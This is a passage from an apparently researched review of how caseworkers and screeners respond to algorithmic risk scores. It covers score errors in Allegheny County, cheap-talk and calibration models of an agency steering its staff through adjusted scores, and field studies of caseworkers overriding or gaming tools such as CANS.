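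Screeners also overrode the high-risk default, which then appeared as a "mandatory screen-in" flag. Staff overrode 34% of all displayed flags and 43% of those the tool displayed by mistake.

That last comparison rests on only 41 referrals with a mistaken flag, according to a 2022 revision of *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* by Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova. With so few cases, the 43% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way, so the difference from 34% could easily be chance.

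The revision covers 10,946 referrals from the same period. The displayed score was correct for only 22% of them, too low for 53% and too high for 24%, although the errors were often small. Missing flags were far more common than mistaken ones. Of the 2,849 referrals that should have had a flag, 1,958 didn't.

Fogliato and colleagues compared referrals that should have had the same score, allowing for the month, the screener and the type of allegation. The odds of an investigation were about 70% higher when the displayed score was too low than when it was correct. The difference can't be a response to the displayed score, since a lower score is no reason to investigate.

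This is probably because the glitch didn't affect cases at random. Two statistical models could partly predict the size of the error from a case's features. Families with understated scores were probably in more trouble than even their corrected scores indicated, and when the county investigated them, it was more likely to offer them services or reopen an earlier case. So screeners may have been reacting to what they heard on the phone and read in the records, without noticing anything wrong with the score.

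Mistaken flags seem to have had the opposite effect. Screeners investigated families with a mistaken flag more often than comparable families without one, and these investigations led to services less often. Neither result met the study's 1% threshold for statistical significance, but both suggest that a flag only a supervisor can override can push screeners into unnecessary investigations.

People don't always correct errors in the same direction, though. Fogliato and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl of calculation mistakes in Maryland's sentencing recommendations. For violent offences, judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly too lenient and discount those that were mistakenly too harsh.

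Allegheny's screeners had advantages that our adviser may lack. They could see the correct family history in the county's data system, and many had learned to screen calls before the tool existed. Even so, they seem to have corrected individual decisions without discovering the fault. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that screeners might have detected it if the tool had shown the inputs behind each score, although they might also have trusted those inputs and stopped checking the original records.

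The wrong scores were an accident in an early version of the tool. The studies show that screeners' decisions were sensitive to wrong scores, at least when the scores were too low, but the studies aren't evidence that any screener suspected the county of steering. They also don't show that screeners can detect a shift over time, because the tool was new and screeners had no history of sound scores to compare with.

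### Do people notice when a model changes?

*What Lies Beneath?* (Mohanty, Lim and Luther, 2025) comes closer to the adviser's problem because it tested whether people notice unannounced model updates. The researchers recruited 252 people online to identify faces in American Civil War photographs, using a ranked list of possible matches from face-recognition software. In each of eight rounds, they randomly assigned each person a model from 2017 or a more accurate one from 2021. After every round but the first, participants said whether they thought the model had changed since the previous round.

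They did no better than guessing, reporting a change 57% of the time when the model had changed and 62% of the time when it hadn't.

The older model returned 378 possible matches on average and the newer one 20, and participants could see these counts side by side when they answered. But the counts had no measurable effect on their answers. Participants relied on how accurate the results had seemed to them, which probably depended on the photograph as well as the model.

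Experienced users can misread a change too, even when they know about it. For two weeks, ten regular users of a website for identifying Civil War photographs switched between the same two models, labelled old and new. Most preferred the new model, but one user noticed little difference. Some thought the old one was slower, although both took the same time to return results.

Participants in the experiment used unfamiliar software for only eight rounds, while an adviser may have read risk scores for years. Mohanty and colleagues accept that longer use might make people better at spotting changes. An adviser also sees a single number, which she can write down and compare. But the experiment is a reason not to rely on impressions, because its participants had useful figures in front of them and still went by their sense of how well the software was doing.

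### From a shift to its cause

An adviser who has counted properly and is sure that the scores have moved still has to work out why. A shift is weaker evidence of steering than it may seem.

Say that before looking at the scores, she thought there was a 10% chance that her agency was steering. She believes that a steering agency would produce a visible shift 90% of the time and an honest one 20% of the time, through retraining, new data or a changing labour market. Out of 1,000 agencies like hers, 100 would be steering, and 90 of those would show a shift. The other 900 would be honest, and 180 of them would show one too. So of the 270 agencies with a visible shift, one third are steering:

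P(steering | shift) = (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 1/3.

Her suspicion has more than tripled, but an innocent cause is still twice as likely.

The probability of steering depends heavily on how often honest agencies' scores move. If the caseworker's agency retrains its model regularly and honest shifts are visible 60% of the time, that probability is only 14%. A modeller who wants to steer caseworkers can therefore hide it behind regular retraining.

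The direction of the shift can help. If steered scores always move the way the agency would like and unsteered scores do so half the time, a shift in that direction raises the probability of steering from one third to one half. Rerunning old files can rule out a change in the clients, but it doesn't distinguish steering from retraining, a fairness constraint or a software fault. To do that, the adviser needs information from outside the scores, such as a notice explaining what the modeller changed.

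If the modeller keeps the average fixed, the overall share of high scores is no more likely to shift at a steering agency than at an honest one, so the adviser should stay at 10% whether or not she sees a shift.

A vague feeling that the scores have changed is no better as evidence of steering. If a caseworker is as good at noticing changes as the participants in the photograph experiment, and if we generously assume that scores change only when an agency is steering, her feeling that something has changed should lower her estimate of the chance of steering from 10% to about 9%.

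All these probabilities are invented. Nobody knows how often agencies steer, so caseworkers will start from different guesses. With the original figures, an adviser who began at 1% would put the chance of steering at about 4% after seeing the shift, while a colleague who already distrusted the agency and began at 50% would put it at 82%.

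## What happens to a score's influence once its user knows it is adjusted?

Suppose a colleague at head office tells our adviser that the agency adjusts the scores, and explains how. She now knows that she is being steered, but she still has to decide what to do with the next score. In *Decision-aid or Controller?*, Xu and Dean (2023) work out mathematically what would happen, first with a user who responds to reports out of habit and then with one who knows what the modeller is doing.

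Three numbers between 0 and 1 describe each case. The modeller considers *m* the right decision, she reports *n*, and the user decides *y*. Higher values are better for the person concerned, which is the reverse of a risk score. In lending, for example, *m* = 0.8 could mean an 80% chance of repaying the loan. The modeller works out *m* from everything on file, *x*, by a rule *m* = *f(x)*. The user takes in only part of the file, *x′*, so she can learn something new from the report. Her response rule, *y* = *g(n, x′)*, gives her decision for each report and each set of features she notices. The modeller wants *y* to be as close to *m* as possible.

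### A user with fixed habits

Xu and Dean take their main example of a response rule from psychology. People tend to overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones, and in 1999 Gonzalez and Wu proposed a formula for this, the linear-in-log-odds rule. It is easiest to read in terms of odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A probability of 0.8 has odds of 4. The rule turns the odds of the report into the odds of the decision:

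*y*/(1 − *y*) = *δ* × [*n*/(1 − *n*)]ᵞ.

The exponent *γ* lies between 0 and 1 and measures how strongly the user responds to differences between reports. At 0 she ignores them. The factor *δ* measures her leniency towards people with the features *x′*, so it can differ, for instance, between women and men.

In one example, a loan manager has *γ* = 0.5 and *δ* = 1, so he takes the square root of the odds. The bank's model gives an applicant a 0.8 chance of repaying, which is odds of 4. The manager treats these as odds of 2 and decides as if the chance were 0.67, which is too cautious for the bank. If the bank knows his habit, it can report 0.94 instead. That is odds of about 16, which he treats as odds of 4, so he arrives at 0.8.

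The bank has corrected a misperception, and the manager might thank it. A more awkward example is a judge who, when deciding on release before trial, is more lenient to women than to men with the same report. To get a decision of 0.4 for both, the modeller reports 0.27 for the woman and 0.64 for the man. Xu and Dean point out that the judge may be prejudiced or may be using what he knows about the two groups, since one study found that women were more likely to turn up in court.

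The modeller has full control over a case, in Xu and Dean's terms, if some report produces the decision she wants:

*g(n, x′)* = *f(x)* for some *n* between 0 and 1.

If a user follows the linear-in-log-odds rule and responds to reports at all, exactly one report will produce the decision the modeller wants, because the decision rises continuously from 0 to 1 as the report does. Other users are harder to control. If a judge never goes above 0.6 for a certain kind of defendant, no report will get him to 0.8. This limit matters only if the modeller sometimes wants more than 0.6 for such defendants.

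### Learning the habits from past decisions

A modeller who wants to do this has to know the user's response rule, and she can get it from the user's past decisions. Taking logarithms turns the rule into a straight line:

log odds of the decision = log *δ* + *γ* × log odds of the report.

Two points are enough to draw a line. Suppose two applicants looked the same to the loan manager, and reports of 0.5 and 0.8 led him to decisions of 0.5 and 0.67. The odds of the report quadrupled while the odds of the decision doubled, so *γ* is 0.5. He did not change even odds, so *δ* is 1. To find out how his leniency varies across kinds of applicant, the modeller also needs records of enough different kinds.

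The modeller can get these records from honest scores, without experimenting on anyone. The model uses more of the file than the user does, so it gives different scores to people who look alike to the user. An agency that has published honest scores for years and recorded the decisions may already have what it needs to start steering users.

Xu and Dean assume, however, that the user follows his rule exactly and that the modeller knows *m* without error. They present their results as best-case limits. Real caseworkers are less consistent, and a modeller would need many more than two cases to estimate their habits.

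### When the user starts decoding

The loan manager responds to 0.94 the same way whatever the bank's reason for reporting it. Xu and Dean next consider a user who understands the adjustment. She judges probabilities correctly, so *γ* is 1, but she wants better treatment for some people than the modeller does.

Suppose this user is our adviser and the numbers represent how much support a client should get. The agency thinks that a woman returning to work merits 0.5. The adviser thinks this is too strict for such women and wants to double the odds (*δ* = 2), which would give her 0.67. The agency and the adviser take turns, each choosing the best rule in response to the other's latest one.

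| Turn | Who changes their rule | Agency's report | Adviser multiplies the reported odds by | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adviser (the agency has to be honest) | 0.50 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Agency | 0.33 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | Adviser | 0.33 | 4 | 0.67 |
| 4 | Agency | 0.20 | 4 | 0.50 |
| 5 | Adviser | 0.20 | 8 | 0.67 |
| 6 | Agency | 0.11 | 8 | 0.50 |

At turn 2 the agency halves the odds and reports 0.33. The adviser doubles them out of habit and arrives at 0.5, as the agency intended. By turn 3 she has understood the new rule, so she reads 0.33 as 0.5, doubles those odds and is back at 0.67. The agency then has to report 0.2, and later 0.11, to get the same decision.

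So the adviser cancels the steering whenever it is her turn. This supports the part of the Graz story in which caseworkers adapt and the modellers' plan stops working. But the client is no worse off here than before the steering began, because an adviser who decodes the score correctly goes back to the decision she originally wanted.

Each true value still has its own report, so the adviser can recover it, but the reports get closer together near zero. After its tenth adjustment, the agency reports a client who merits 0.2 as 0.0002 and one who merits 0.8 as 0.004. If the adviser's screen rounds to whole percentages, it shows 0% for every client who merits up to about 0.83. On her next turn she multiplies the odds by 2,048, so she gives no support to a client shown at 0% and 0.95 to a client shown at 1%.

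In the limit, the agency reports 0 for everybody whose actual score is below 1. The adviser treats a 0 as 0 and anything above it as 1. The reports are then useless to her, and the agency can no longer use them to control her.

In this version, each side chooses the best result for the current turn without considering how the other will respond. An agency that anticipated turn 3 might not make its move in turn 2.

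### How much can still get through

Xu and Dean therefore also let both sides choose simultaneously, each knowing the other's goal. This is a version of cheap talk, a game in which an informed party sends a deciding party messages that can't be verified and don't directly affect either side's payoff. Crawford and Sobel (1982) gave the standard analysis in *Strategic Information Transmission*. They look for an equilibrium, a pair of rules in which neither side would gain by changing only its own.

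Exact reports can't be part of an equilibrium when the two sides disagree. If the adviser believes them, the agency will shade them, and if every value still has its own shaded report, she will undo the shading. Crawford and Sobel proved that the informed party always ends up dividing the range into intervals and reporting, in effect, only which interval the case is in. These are partition equilibria. (Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the published proof and corrected it, and the theorem stands.)

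In his lecture slides *Cheap Talk*, Mark Dean (2017) works through a simple case. Put in terms of an adviser and an agency, *m* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The agency wants a decision of *m*, the adviser wants *m* + 0.1, and each side's loss is the squared distance between the decision and the one it wants. The calculation lets the adviser go above 1, as if she could add to the usual maximum.

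Suppose the agency offers to tell a caseworker whether a client is below or above 0.5. If she believed the message, she would take the middle of the interval and add 0.1, which gives 0.35 for "below" and 0.85 for "above". But then the agency would call a client at 0.55 "below", because 0.35 is closer to what it wants than 0.85. The caseworker can foresee this, so she can't take the message literally.

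The messages are credible only if the agency is indifferent between them for a client exactly at the cut-off, *c*. With a disagreement of *a*, the adviser's two decisions are *c*/2 + *a* and (1 + *c*)/2 + *a*, and *c* has to lie halfway between them:

*c* = *c*/2 + 1/4 + *a*, so *c* = 1/2 + 2*a*.

When *a* is 0.1, the cut-off is 0.7. The adviser chooses 0.45 when she hears "below 0.7" and 0.95 when she hears "above 0.7". A client at 0.7 is 0.25 away from both decisions, and for any other client the agency prefers the decision that a truthful report leads to.

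A third message won't work, because each interval has to be shorter than the one below it by 4*a*, here 0.4, and three such intervals don't fit between 0 and 1. When the disagreement reaches 0.25, the upper of the two intervals shrinks to nothing, and the agency can't convey anything.

The intervals are longest at the bottom because the adviser knows that the agency wants lower decisions than she does, so she has reason to doubt it when it reports a low value. The agency can be more precise when it reports a high value, because a high value goes against its interest.

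The table applies Mark Dean's formula to four levels of disagreement. The losses are averages over all clients, and the third and fourth columns assume the two sides use as many intervals as they can.

| Disagreement | Most intervals possible | Adviser's loss | Agency's loss | Agency's loss if she could rely on exact reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.018 | 0.0025 |
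| 0.10 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.041 | 0.010 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.146 | 0.063 |

Even a disagreement of one point in a hundred reduces a continuous scale to seven bands. Xu and Dean write that the maximum number of bands is "nondecreasing" in the disagreement. This is evidently a slip for "nonincreasing", since they then explain that the best equilibria are more informative when the two sides' aims are closer, as Crawford and Sobel had found.

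The last column shows how much the agency loses by being able to steer. With a disagreement of 0.1, its loss is 0.041, but it would be 0.010 if the adviser got exact reports and added her 0.1 every time. A 2024 lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare explains why. With squared losses, the uncertainty that remains after the message hurts both sides equally, and the disagreement adds only a fixed amount. To get the smaller loss, the agency would need some way to bind itself publicly to a reporting rule. A promise to be honest wouldn't be enough, because the adviser knows that if she believed it, the agency could shade every report by 0.1 and cut its loss almost to zero.

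### Ignoring the scores altogether

The agency's reports may convey no information even when they could. If the adviser ignores every report, the agency has no reason to make its reports informative, and if they are uninformative, she is right to ignore them. Economists call this a babbling equilibrium. Sobel (2007), in *Signaling Games*, notes that it exists in every cheap-talk game that has an equilibrium, even when both sides want the same thing. So an office's staff could keep ignoring its scores even if no one is using the scores to steer them.

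Crawford and Sobel show that, under further assumptions, both sides prefer the equilibrium with the most intervals, at least before either knows the details of the case. That gives the two sides a reason to settle on it, but the theory doesn't explain how they would do so.

Babbling is also the only possible outcome if the agency wants the same decision whatever the facts. Sobel points out that messages can carry information only if the sender would want different decisions in different cases. Suppose the agency has courses to fill and wants every client to get a place. It would give every client whichever score makes a place most likely, and an adviser who knew this would learn nothing from the score. An agency with a moderate bias, which still wants needier clients to get more, can convey some information.

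The agency can sometimes credibly rank clients even when it can't credibly score them. Sobel describes work by Chakraborty and Harbaugh on senders who have several things to report. If the agency wants slightly less support for everyone, it has no reason to lie about which of two clients needs support more. Ranking wouldn't have helped in Graz, where the modellers and the caseworkers disagreed about which clients should come first.

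Disagreement can vary across the scale. An adviser who doubles the odds wants 17 points more than the agency for a client at 0.5, but only two points more at 0.02 and one at 0.98. The two sides almost agree near the ends, so Xu and Dean apply the partition result only to the range in between. They call the cases at the ends unambiguous.

Many real tools sort cases into bands, such as Estonia's, which run from very low to high. An agency may use bands for ordinary reasons, such as making the ratings easy to read, so they are not a sign that its staff and modellers are playing this game.

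*Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* tested Crawford and Sobel's model in laboratory experiments. The results supported the model's main prediction, that less information gets through when the two players' preferences diverge. Average payoffs were close to those of the most informative equilibrium, but senders' messages were consistently more informative than the model predicts. Sobel cites other experiments in which some people were reluctant to lie even when they would have gained by lying. A statistician in an employment agency may feel the same reluctance, although she could find it easier to change a parameter in a model than to lie to a colleague's face.

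### Where the model parts from casework

Xu and Dean assume that the user knows nothing the modeller doesn't. Of their assumptions, this one fits casework worst, since one reason for leaving decisions to caseworkers is that they learn things the data doesn't show. Suppose the agency's data put a client at 0.5, and our adviser goes to 0.67 because the client told her something that really does double the odds. An agency that looks only at its records sees a habit of doubling the odds. It reports 0.33 so that she will arrive at 0.5, which now leads to the wrong decision even by the agency's own standards. Xu and Dean suggest that a modeller could ask users for their private information, or try to correct only their biases, but they say the two are difficult to separate.

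Caseworkers also lose less by ignoring a score when they have private information. The adviser in the cheap-talk example has only the agency's message to rely on, while a caseworker who has just interviewed the client can also use what they learned in the interview.

In the model, the size of the disagreement is also common knowledge, meaning that each side knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on. The adviser can recover the unadjusted score from a 0.33 only because she knows exactly how much the agency has changed it. Suppose she thinks the agency divides the odds by three when it really divides them by two. She takes a 0.33 to mean 0.6, doubles the odds and decides 0.75, which is higher than she would have chosen had she known the real adjustment.

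She can make the same mistake about an honest agency, and mistaken suspicion can do damage that correct suspicion would not. If the agency truthfully reports 0.5 and she suspects it of halving the odds, she decides 0.8 instead of the 0.67 she would have chosen if she had trusted it. That moves her decision further from the agency's own view and puts it 13 points above her own target.

Xu and Dean leave open how the user finds out about the adjustment. In the game with turns, she knows the agency's new rule when her turn comes. In practice, one adviser could take months to notice even a ten-point rise in the share of high scores. If every turn takes that long, the agency may get its way for most of a year before she responds, and the reports may never get near zero.

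Finally, the true value *m* stays the same whatever the adviser does, whereas sending a client on a course changes the risk of long-term unemployment. An adviser who correctly decodes an old forecast still has to work out whether it assumed she would send the client on a course.

### Users who check the record instead

Our adviser may just compare past scores with what happened and rely on the scores as long as the two match, without reasoning about the agency's strategy. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2024) studies an informed forecaster who faces a user like this. The user takes each forecast at face value while the record is calibrated, and stops following the forecasts when it isn't.

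Such a forecaster can't exaggerate for long if losing the user's trust would hurt her enough, but she can still make her forecasts vaguer by merging groups of cases and giving each merged group its true average. In Jain and Perchet's example, the chance of rain is 80% after a rainy day and 20% after a dry one. A forecaster who says 100% and 0% will fail the check. One who says 60% and 40% can pass it, as long as two thirds of her 60% days are really 80% days and the rest are 20% days.

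This leaves room for steering. Suppose half the clients have a 20% risk of long-term unemployment and half have an 80% risk, and the adviser offers a course to anyone with a score of 50% or more. With honest scores, she offers it to half of them. If the agency gives everyone a score of 50%, she offers it to them all, and the scores are still calibrated, provided that decisions don't affect outcomes, as Jain and Perchet assume. The adviser's check would never detect this, although she might wonder why every client has the same score.

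Some forecasters fail the check. In *Costly miscalibration*, Guo and Shmaya (2021) looked at the American property site Redfin, whose "hot" label meant that a home had at least a 70% chance of an accepted offer within two weeks. Of the 2,150 hot homes they tracked around Chicago, 53.1% had an accepted offer in that time. This shows that the label was inaccurate, but not why or whether buyers noticed.

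Guo and Shmaya use the example to introduce a model in which the platform faces a penalty, such as damage to its reputation, when its claims differ from the true frequencies. The platform always wants the customer to buy, so without the penalty it couldn't persuade anyone who was inclined not to. Customers can take its forecasts at face value when the penalty is large, but when it is small, the platform makes more extreme claims and customers act on a favourable one only some of the time. A caseworker who follows high scores in some cases and not in others could be responding similarly to an agency that has little to lose from being wrong, though she could also have any of the ordinary reasons for an override.

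A hotline screener's record of past cases may be skewed, since she mostly finds out about the families she sends for investigation. *Naive calibration* (Antler and Bachi, 2026) models a similar situation, in which someone learns what a signal means by comparing past signals with past outcomes, but her own actions affect which outcomes get into the data. Antler and Bachi show that her learning reaches a steady state.

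### Reputation

Agencies and caseworkers deal with each other for years, so an agency that steers caseworkers now may lose influence over them later. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) shows how someone whose motives are uncertain can become credible by being consistently accurate. Wanting that credibility can keep a biased adviser honest for a while, but in some situations the adviser gains by eventually using it to mislead. An agency could publish accurate scores in ordinary years and adjust them in the one year when it badly wants a different result. A long record of accuracy is some evidence that an agency is honest, but a patient agency with other aims would build the same record.

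Honest modellers face a different problem, which Morris (2001) set out in *Political Correctness* using a two-period model. In each period the truth is 0 or 1, with equal chances, and an adviser receives a signal that is usually right. The decision-maker doesn't know whether she shares his aims or is biased and always wants a higher decision. He hears her message, decides, learns the truth and revises his opinion of her before the second period.

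In the employment agency example, the modellers take the role of Morris's adviser, and the agency's adviser is the decision-maker. Each year the modellers examine whether women's need for courses has risen, and their finding is right 75% of the time. The agency's adviser thinks the modellers are equally likely to be neutral or to always want more women on courses. Suppose neutral modellers report what they find, and partisan ones report a rise every time.

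If the modellers report a rise and there really was one, the adviser should now think it less likely that they are neutral. Neutral modellers would have reported it 75% of the time and partisan ones always would have, so by Bayes' rule the probability that they are neutral is

(0.5 × 0.75) / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 1) = 43%.

They lost some of her trust even though they were honest and right. If they had turned out to be wrong, the figure would have dropped to 20%. If they had reported no rise, she would have known for certain that they were neutral.

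The caseworker's trust in the modellers affects how she responds to their report the following year. If she fully trusts them, a report of a rise increases her estimate of the chance that one occurred from 50% to 75%. If she thinks there is only a 43% chance that they are neutral, the same report increases it to 57%. Neutral modellers who find a rise this year therefore have a reason not to report it and to leave women's scores at their historical level, so that she will give their report more weight next year.

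Once modellers start reporting no rise to protect their reputation, such a report is less informative. Morris proves that if later decisions matter enough compared with the current one, no information gets through in the first period, even though the neutral modellers and the adviser want exactly the same thing.

Concern for reputation can also make biased advisers exaggerate less and help the decision-maker learn whom to trust. Its overall effect can therefore be good or bad, and he doesn't conclude that decision-makers should stop judging their advisers. His result depends on advisers having uncertain information that they can't prove they received. If they could show afterwards what they had seen, their concern for reputation could keep them honest. A statistical model leaves records, so an agency might be able to show what score its model had produced before anyone adjusted it, if the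 agency kept the output and someone was allowed to inspect it.

A caseworker could also threaten to ignore all future scores if the agency manipulates even one. Kivinen and Kuzmics (2025) examine this strategy in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, using a game that the two sides repeat indefinitely, with a new case each time. If the truth comes out after every case and both sides care enough about the future, the threat can keep the agency honest and let the caseworker make the decisions she wants.

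A caseworker's threat to ignore adjusted scores is hard to carry out, because ignoring them hurts her as well as the agency. Both would rather forget the matter and start again, and an agency that expects this has little reason to fear the threat. Kivinen and Kuzmics prove that no arrangement that holds up when both sides can start again gives the decision-maker everything she wants, or close to it. The efficient arrangements that do hold up are usually compromises.

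In the earlier example, the adviser might add 0.07 to honest reports instead of 0.1. The agency's average loss would then be about 0.005, compared with 0.041 in the one-off game, and the adviser's would be about 0.001, compared with 0.031. A real agency would find this arrangement hard to sustain, because outcomes arrive a year or more later and depend partly on what the adviser decided.

Kivinen and Kuzmics describe a second way to reach the same compromise. The agency skews its reports, and the adviser knows this but acts as if she believed them. Her decisions therefore look like those of a caseworker who trusts the scores.

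## What do caseworkers do with scores they doubt?

Recordings of caseworkers' discussions can show what they thought of a score, which records of their decisions rarely do. Eiermann and colleagues studied transcripts of meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, in which teams of child welfare workers decide which reports of possible maltreatment to investigate. The county had recently introduced a tool that scores each child from 1 to 20 for the risk of removal from home within two years. The county chose at random which teams could see the scores, and it filmed 52 meetings. Eleven recordings failed to save properly, which left 41 meetings and 207 reports.

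Teams spent about 12 minutes on each report. They read the family's history and the new allegations, discussed them and reached a view. Teams with access to the score were supposed to look at it only after that, and then consider it in their final decision. In three hours of training, they had learned that the score didn't reflect the current allegations and didn't oblige them to do anything.

### Ignoring the score

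A high score changed a team's decision in only two cases. One team had been about to close a report of physical abuse. After seeing a score of 16, a member urged the others to reconsider some cuts that might have been scratches. Another team had decided not to pursue an allegation of sexual abuse because the child already had an open case. When the score was 20, they alerted the colleagues handling that case and proposed a joint investigation.

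More often, teams found something wrong with a score they disagreed with, but they never questioned one that matched their own judgment. One team closed a report with a score of 19 because the concerns were "from the past" and the agency had already investigated them. Others blamed high scores on a parent's drinking, or on old allegations against a parent with whom the child no longer stayed overnight. One caseworker admitted being surprised by a score but added, "For the most part it doesn't change what I think."

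Eiermann and colleagues also tested whether children with higher scores were more likely to be investigated, and found no significant association. But the sample is small, and at the 95% confidence level the result is still compatible with a child scored 20 having about three times the odds of investigation of a child scored 1. The transcripts are better evidence, although the teams knew researchers would be watching.

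Eiermann and colleagues found no principled resistance to the tool, and no sign that caseworkers saw it as a threat to their authority. They suggest this may be because the tool was new, or because child welfare workers have shorter careers and less power than the judges and parole board members in other studies.

A score can also lose influence after staff get used to it. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) studies a large county in the western United States that introduced a similar tool in December 2021. Because of a technical limitation, teams that met in the morning could see the score but those that met in the afternoon could not. The data cover October 2020 to September 2023 and contain almost 130,000 observations, each for one child in one report.

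The effects were modest. When teams used the tool, they were about nine percentage points less likely to investigate children in the second-lowest of its five risk bands, after adjusting for supervisor, date and type of case. But teams chose whether to use it, so the cases in which they did may have been unusual. When Haim and Vaithianathan compared cases by whether the score was available, rather than whether teams used it, the difference was about four percentage points.

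They report that the effects came mostly in the early months and then faded, but don't establish why. Staff may have learned from the model or learned to disregard it. The novelty may have worn off, or the predictions may have become less accurate. Recorded use of the tool rose over the same period, so staff hadn't just stopped opening it.

The gap between morning and afternoon teams would narrow if staff learned from the scores, but also if they disregarded them. Staff sign up for sessions as their schedules allow, so someone who has learned from the scores in the morning can apply the lesson in the afternoon. Afternoon decisions should then gradually come to resemble the morning teams' early decisions. If staff were disregarding the scores, morning decisions should return to what they were before the launch. Haim and Vaithianathan offer learning as an explanation for the fading, but this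 is hard to reconcile with their argument that learning doesn't threaten their comparison because staff saw too few scores to learn much.

The fading is poorly documented, since no table or chart in the paper shows how the estimated effect changed over time. The abstract describes a difference-in-differences design, which would compare the change in morning decisions after the launch with the change in afternoon decisions. But according to the paper's limitations section, unreliable timestamps made this impossible. After the launch, morning teams investigated 48% of cases and afternoon teams 37%, although the average risk score was the same. Without knowing how large that gap was before the launch, one can't tell how much the scores changed it.

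### Using only the extreme scores

The Douglas teams did pay attention to very high and very low scores. They had to choose between investigating a report and closing it, and a middling score didn't favour either. One team that was already unsure what to do responded to a score of 8 with "eh?", and a member of another team called 12 "a very neutral number for me".

The screen also showed the percentage of children with each score who were later removed from home, which was under 5% for scores below 9 and 35% for a score of 20. Teams could have picked a percentage above which they would always investigate, but they discussed only the scores from 1 to 20.

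Haim and Vaithianathan found some signs of a similar pattern. The county tool they studied sorts scores into bands, each with a label and a colour, and they compared cases just above and just below the lines between bands. Moving from "high" (orange) to "very high" (red) made a team more likely to investigate. Most of the other lines made no difference, and moving from "very low" to "low" unexpectedly made an investigation less likely. Cases just either side of a line have almost the same predicted risk, so the teams seem to have reacted to the red label.

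If caseworkers use scores this way, an agency that wanted to steer them would gain nothing by raising a Douglas child's score from 8 to 12, because *d(12)*, in the notation used earlier, was about the same as *d(8)*. But where a label matters, the agency could change a decision by raising a score from just below the red line to just above it. A caseworker who watches for large shifts would probably miss this.

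### Overriding the recommendation

Caseworkers may also take a score seriously and still decide against it. For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues watched and interviewed nine hotline screeners and four supervisors in Allegheny County. They saw the screeners take 32 calls and use the tool to make recommendations on seven of them. They also saw two of the supervisors make 14 decisions with the tool.

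The staff said they overrode scores mainly because of what callers told them and what they knew about the family. In one case, a screener thought a high score came from the records of a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. In another, the score was low, but staff decided to investigate because the caller had described worrying behaviour by a visiting relative, whom the tool didn't take into account. Staff also discounted high scores they attributed to parents repeatedly reporting each other during a dispute.

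Some also followed scores they thought were wrong. The county's analysts held monthly meetings about how often staff overrode the high-risk default. Staff believed they had sometimes overridden it too often, although nobody had told them the limit. One said, "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool". Staff also had to write an explanation when they overrode the default, which they found tedious. Several believed they disagreed with the tool less than they used to, partly because they had given up on improving it through feedback. Someone who looked only at the override rate could mistake this for growing trust.

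The same research group studied how overrides affected Black and white families. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared the decisions of Allegheny's staff with those the scores alone would have produced if the county had investigated every child with a score of 15 or more. The county then sent the group better data, and they recalculated everything in an *Extended Analysis* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022). For cases where staff had a choice, the table gives the revised share of reported children whom the county investigated, or would have investigated based on the scores alone.

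| | Black children | White children | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool, January 2015 to July 2016 | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Staff with the tool, August 2016 to May 2018 | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Scores alone, August 2016 to May 2018 | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

Staff therefore cut by more than half the gap that the scores alone would have produced. But their decisions were almost the same as before the tool arrived. Screeners who ignored the tool could have produced the same figures, so the figures alone don't show that anyone was trying to correct it. In a 2022 blog post about the study, GroupLens accepts that staff may not have narrowed the gap intentionally. The post describes a screener who set aside old criminal records because a prison term ten years ago had no bearing on the family's present situation.

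Another weakness of the comparison is that Stapleton and colleagues used the corrected scores for the period of the software fault, so some apparent disagreements were with scores that the screener never saw. The new data also reversed one of the original results. In the first analysis, the scores alone were 4.5 percentage points more accurate than the staff, but in the second they were two points less accurate. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they couldn't say which was better.

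Scores do not always widen racial gaps. In the trial reported in *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), giving staff access to a score reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children.

Experience also affects how closely staff follow the score. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that senior Allegheny screeners sent more families for investigation than junior ones did, even when the score and case features were the same. Less experienced screeners' decisions matched the scores more closely than those of seniors who had worked without the tool. Seniors may have more skill, or they may just be keeping older habits. If experience also gives them a better idea of the historical level for each kind of family, seniors may be both the best placed to notice steering and the least influenced by it.

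### Altering the inputs

Some caseworkers change what they enter to get the result they want from the tool. Saxena and Guha (2023), in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, describe this practice at a private non-profit agency that provides child welfare services for the state of Wisconsin. Over two years, Saxena observed 80 meetings and interviewed 20 staff members, most of them experienced.

The Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths (CANS) tool rates a foster child's current needs and doesn't predict risk. A caseworker fills in 104 items with information from the foster parents. An algorithm uses the answers to recommend mental health services and a level of foster care, and to calculate the state's payments to the foster parents, which are higher for children with greater needs.

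Caseworkers exaggerated children's needs to raise these payments, and they gave three reasons. Good foster homes are scarce, and more money helps keep a child in one. Staff also thought the usual rates were too low, and some foster parents pressured them. A supervisor described foster parents who had received $1,500 for one child and then demanded the same for the next. New caseworkers learned from colleagues how to raise the ratings without attracting attention.

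The payment rules gave them another reason. Staff repeat the assessment every six months, and if a child is doing better, the payment falls. Foster parents who take a child to therapy and help him settle can therefore be paid less than those who do nothing.

Staff changed ratings for other reasons too. One child had a severe mental health crisis around the holidays every year, and a foster parent had to stop working to look after him. The assessment covers only the past 30 days, so caseworkers raised his ratings in advance. They also adjusted ratings when the recommended type of placement had no room.

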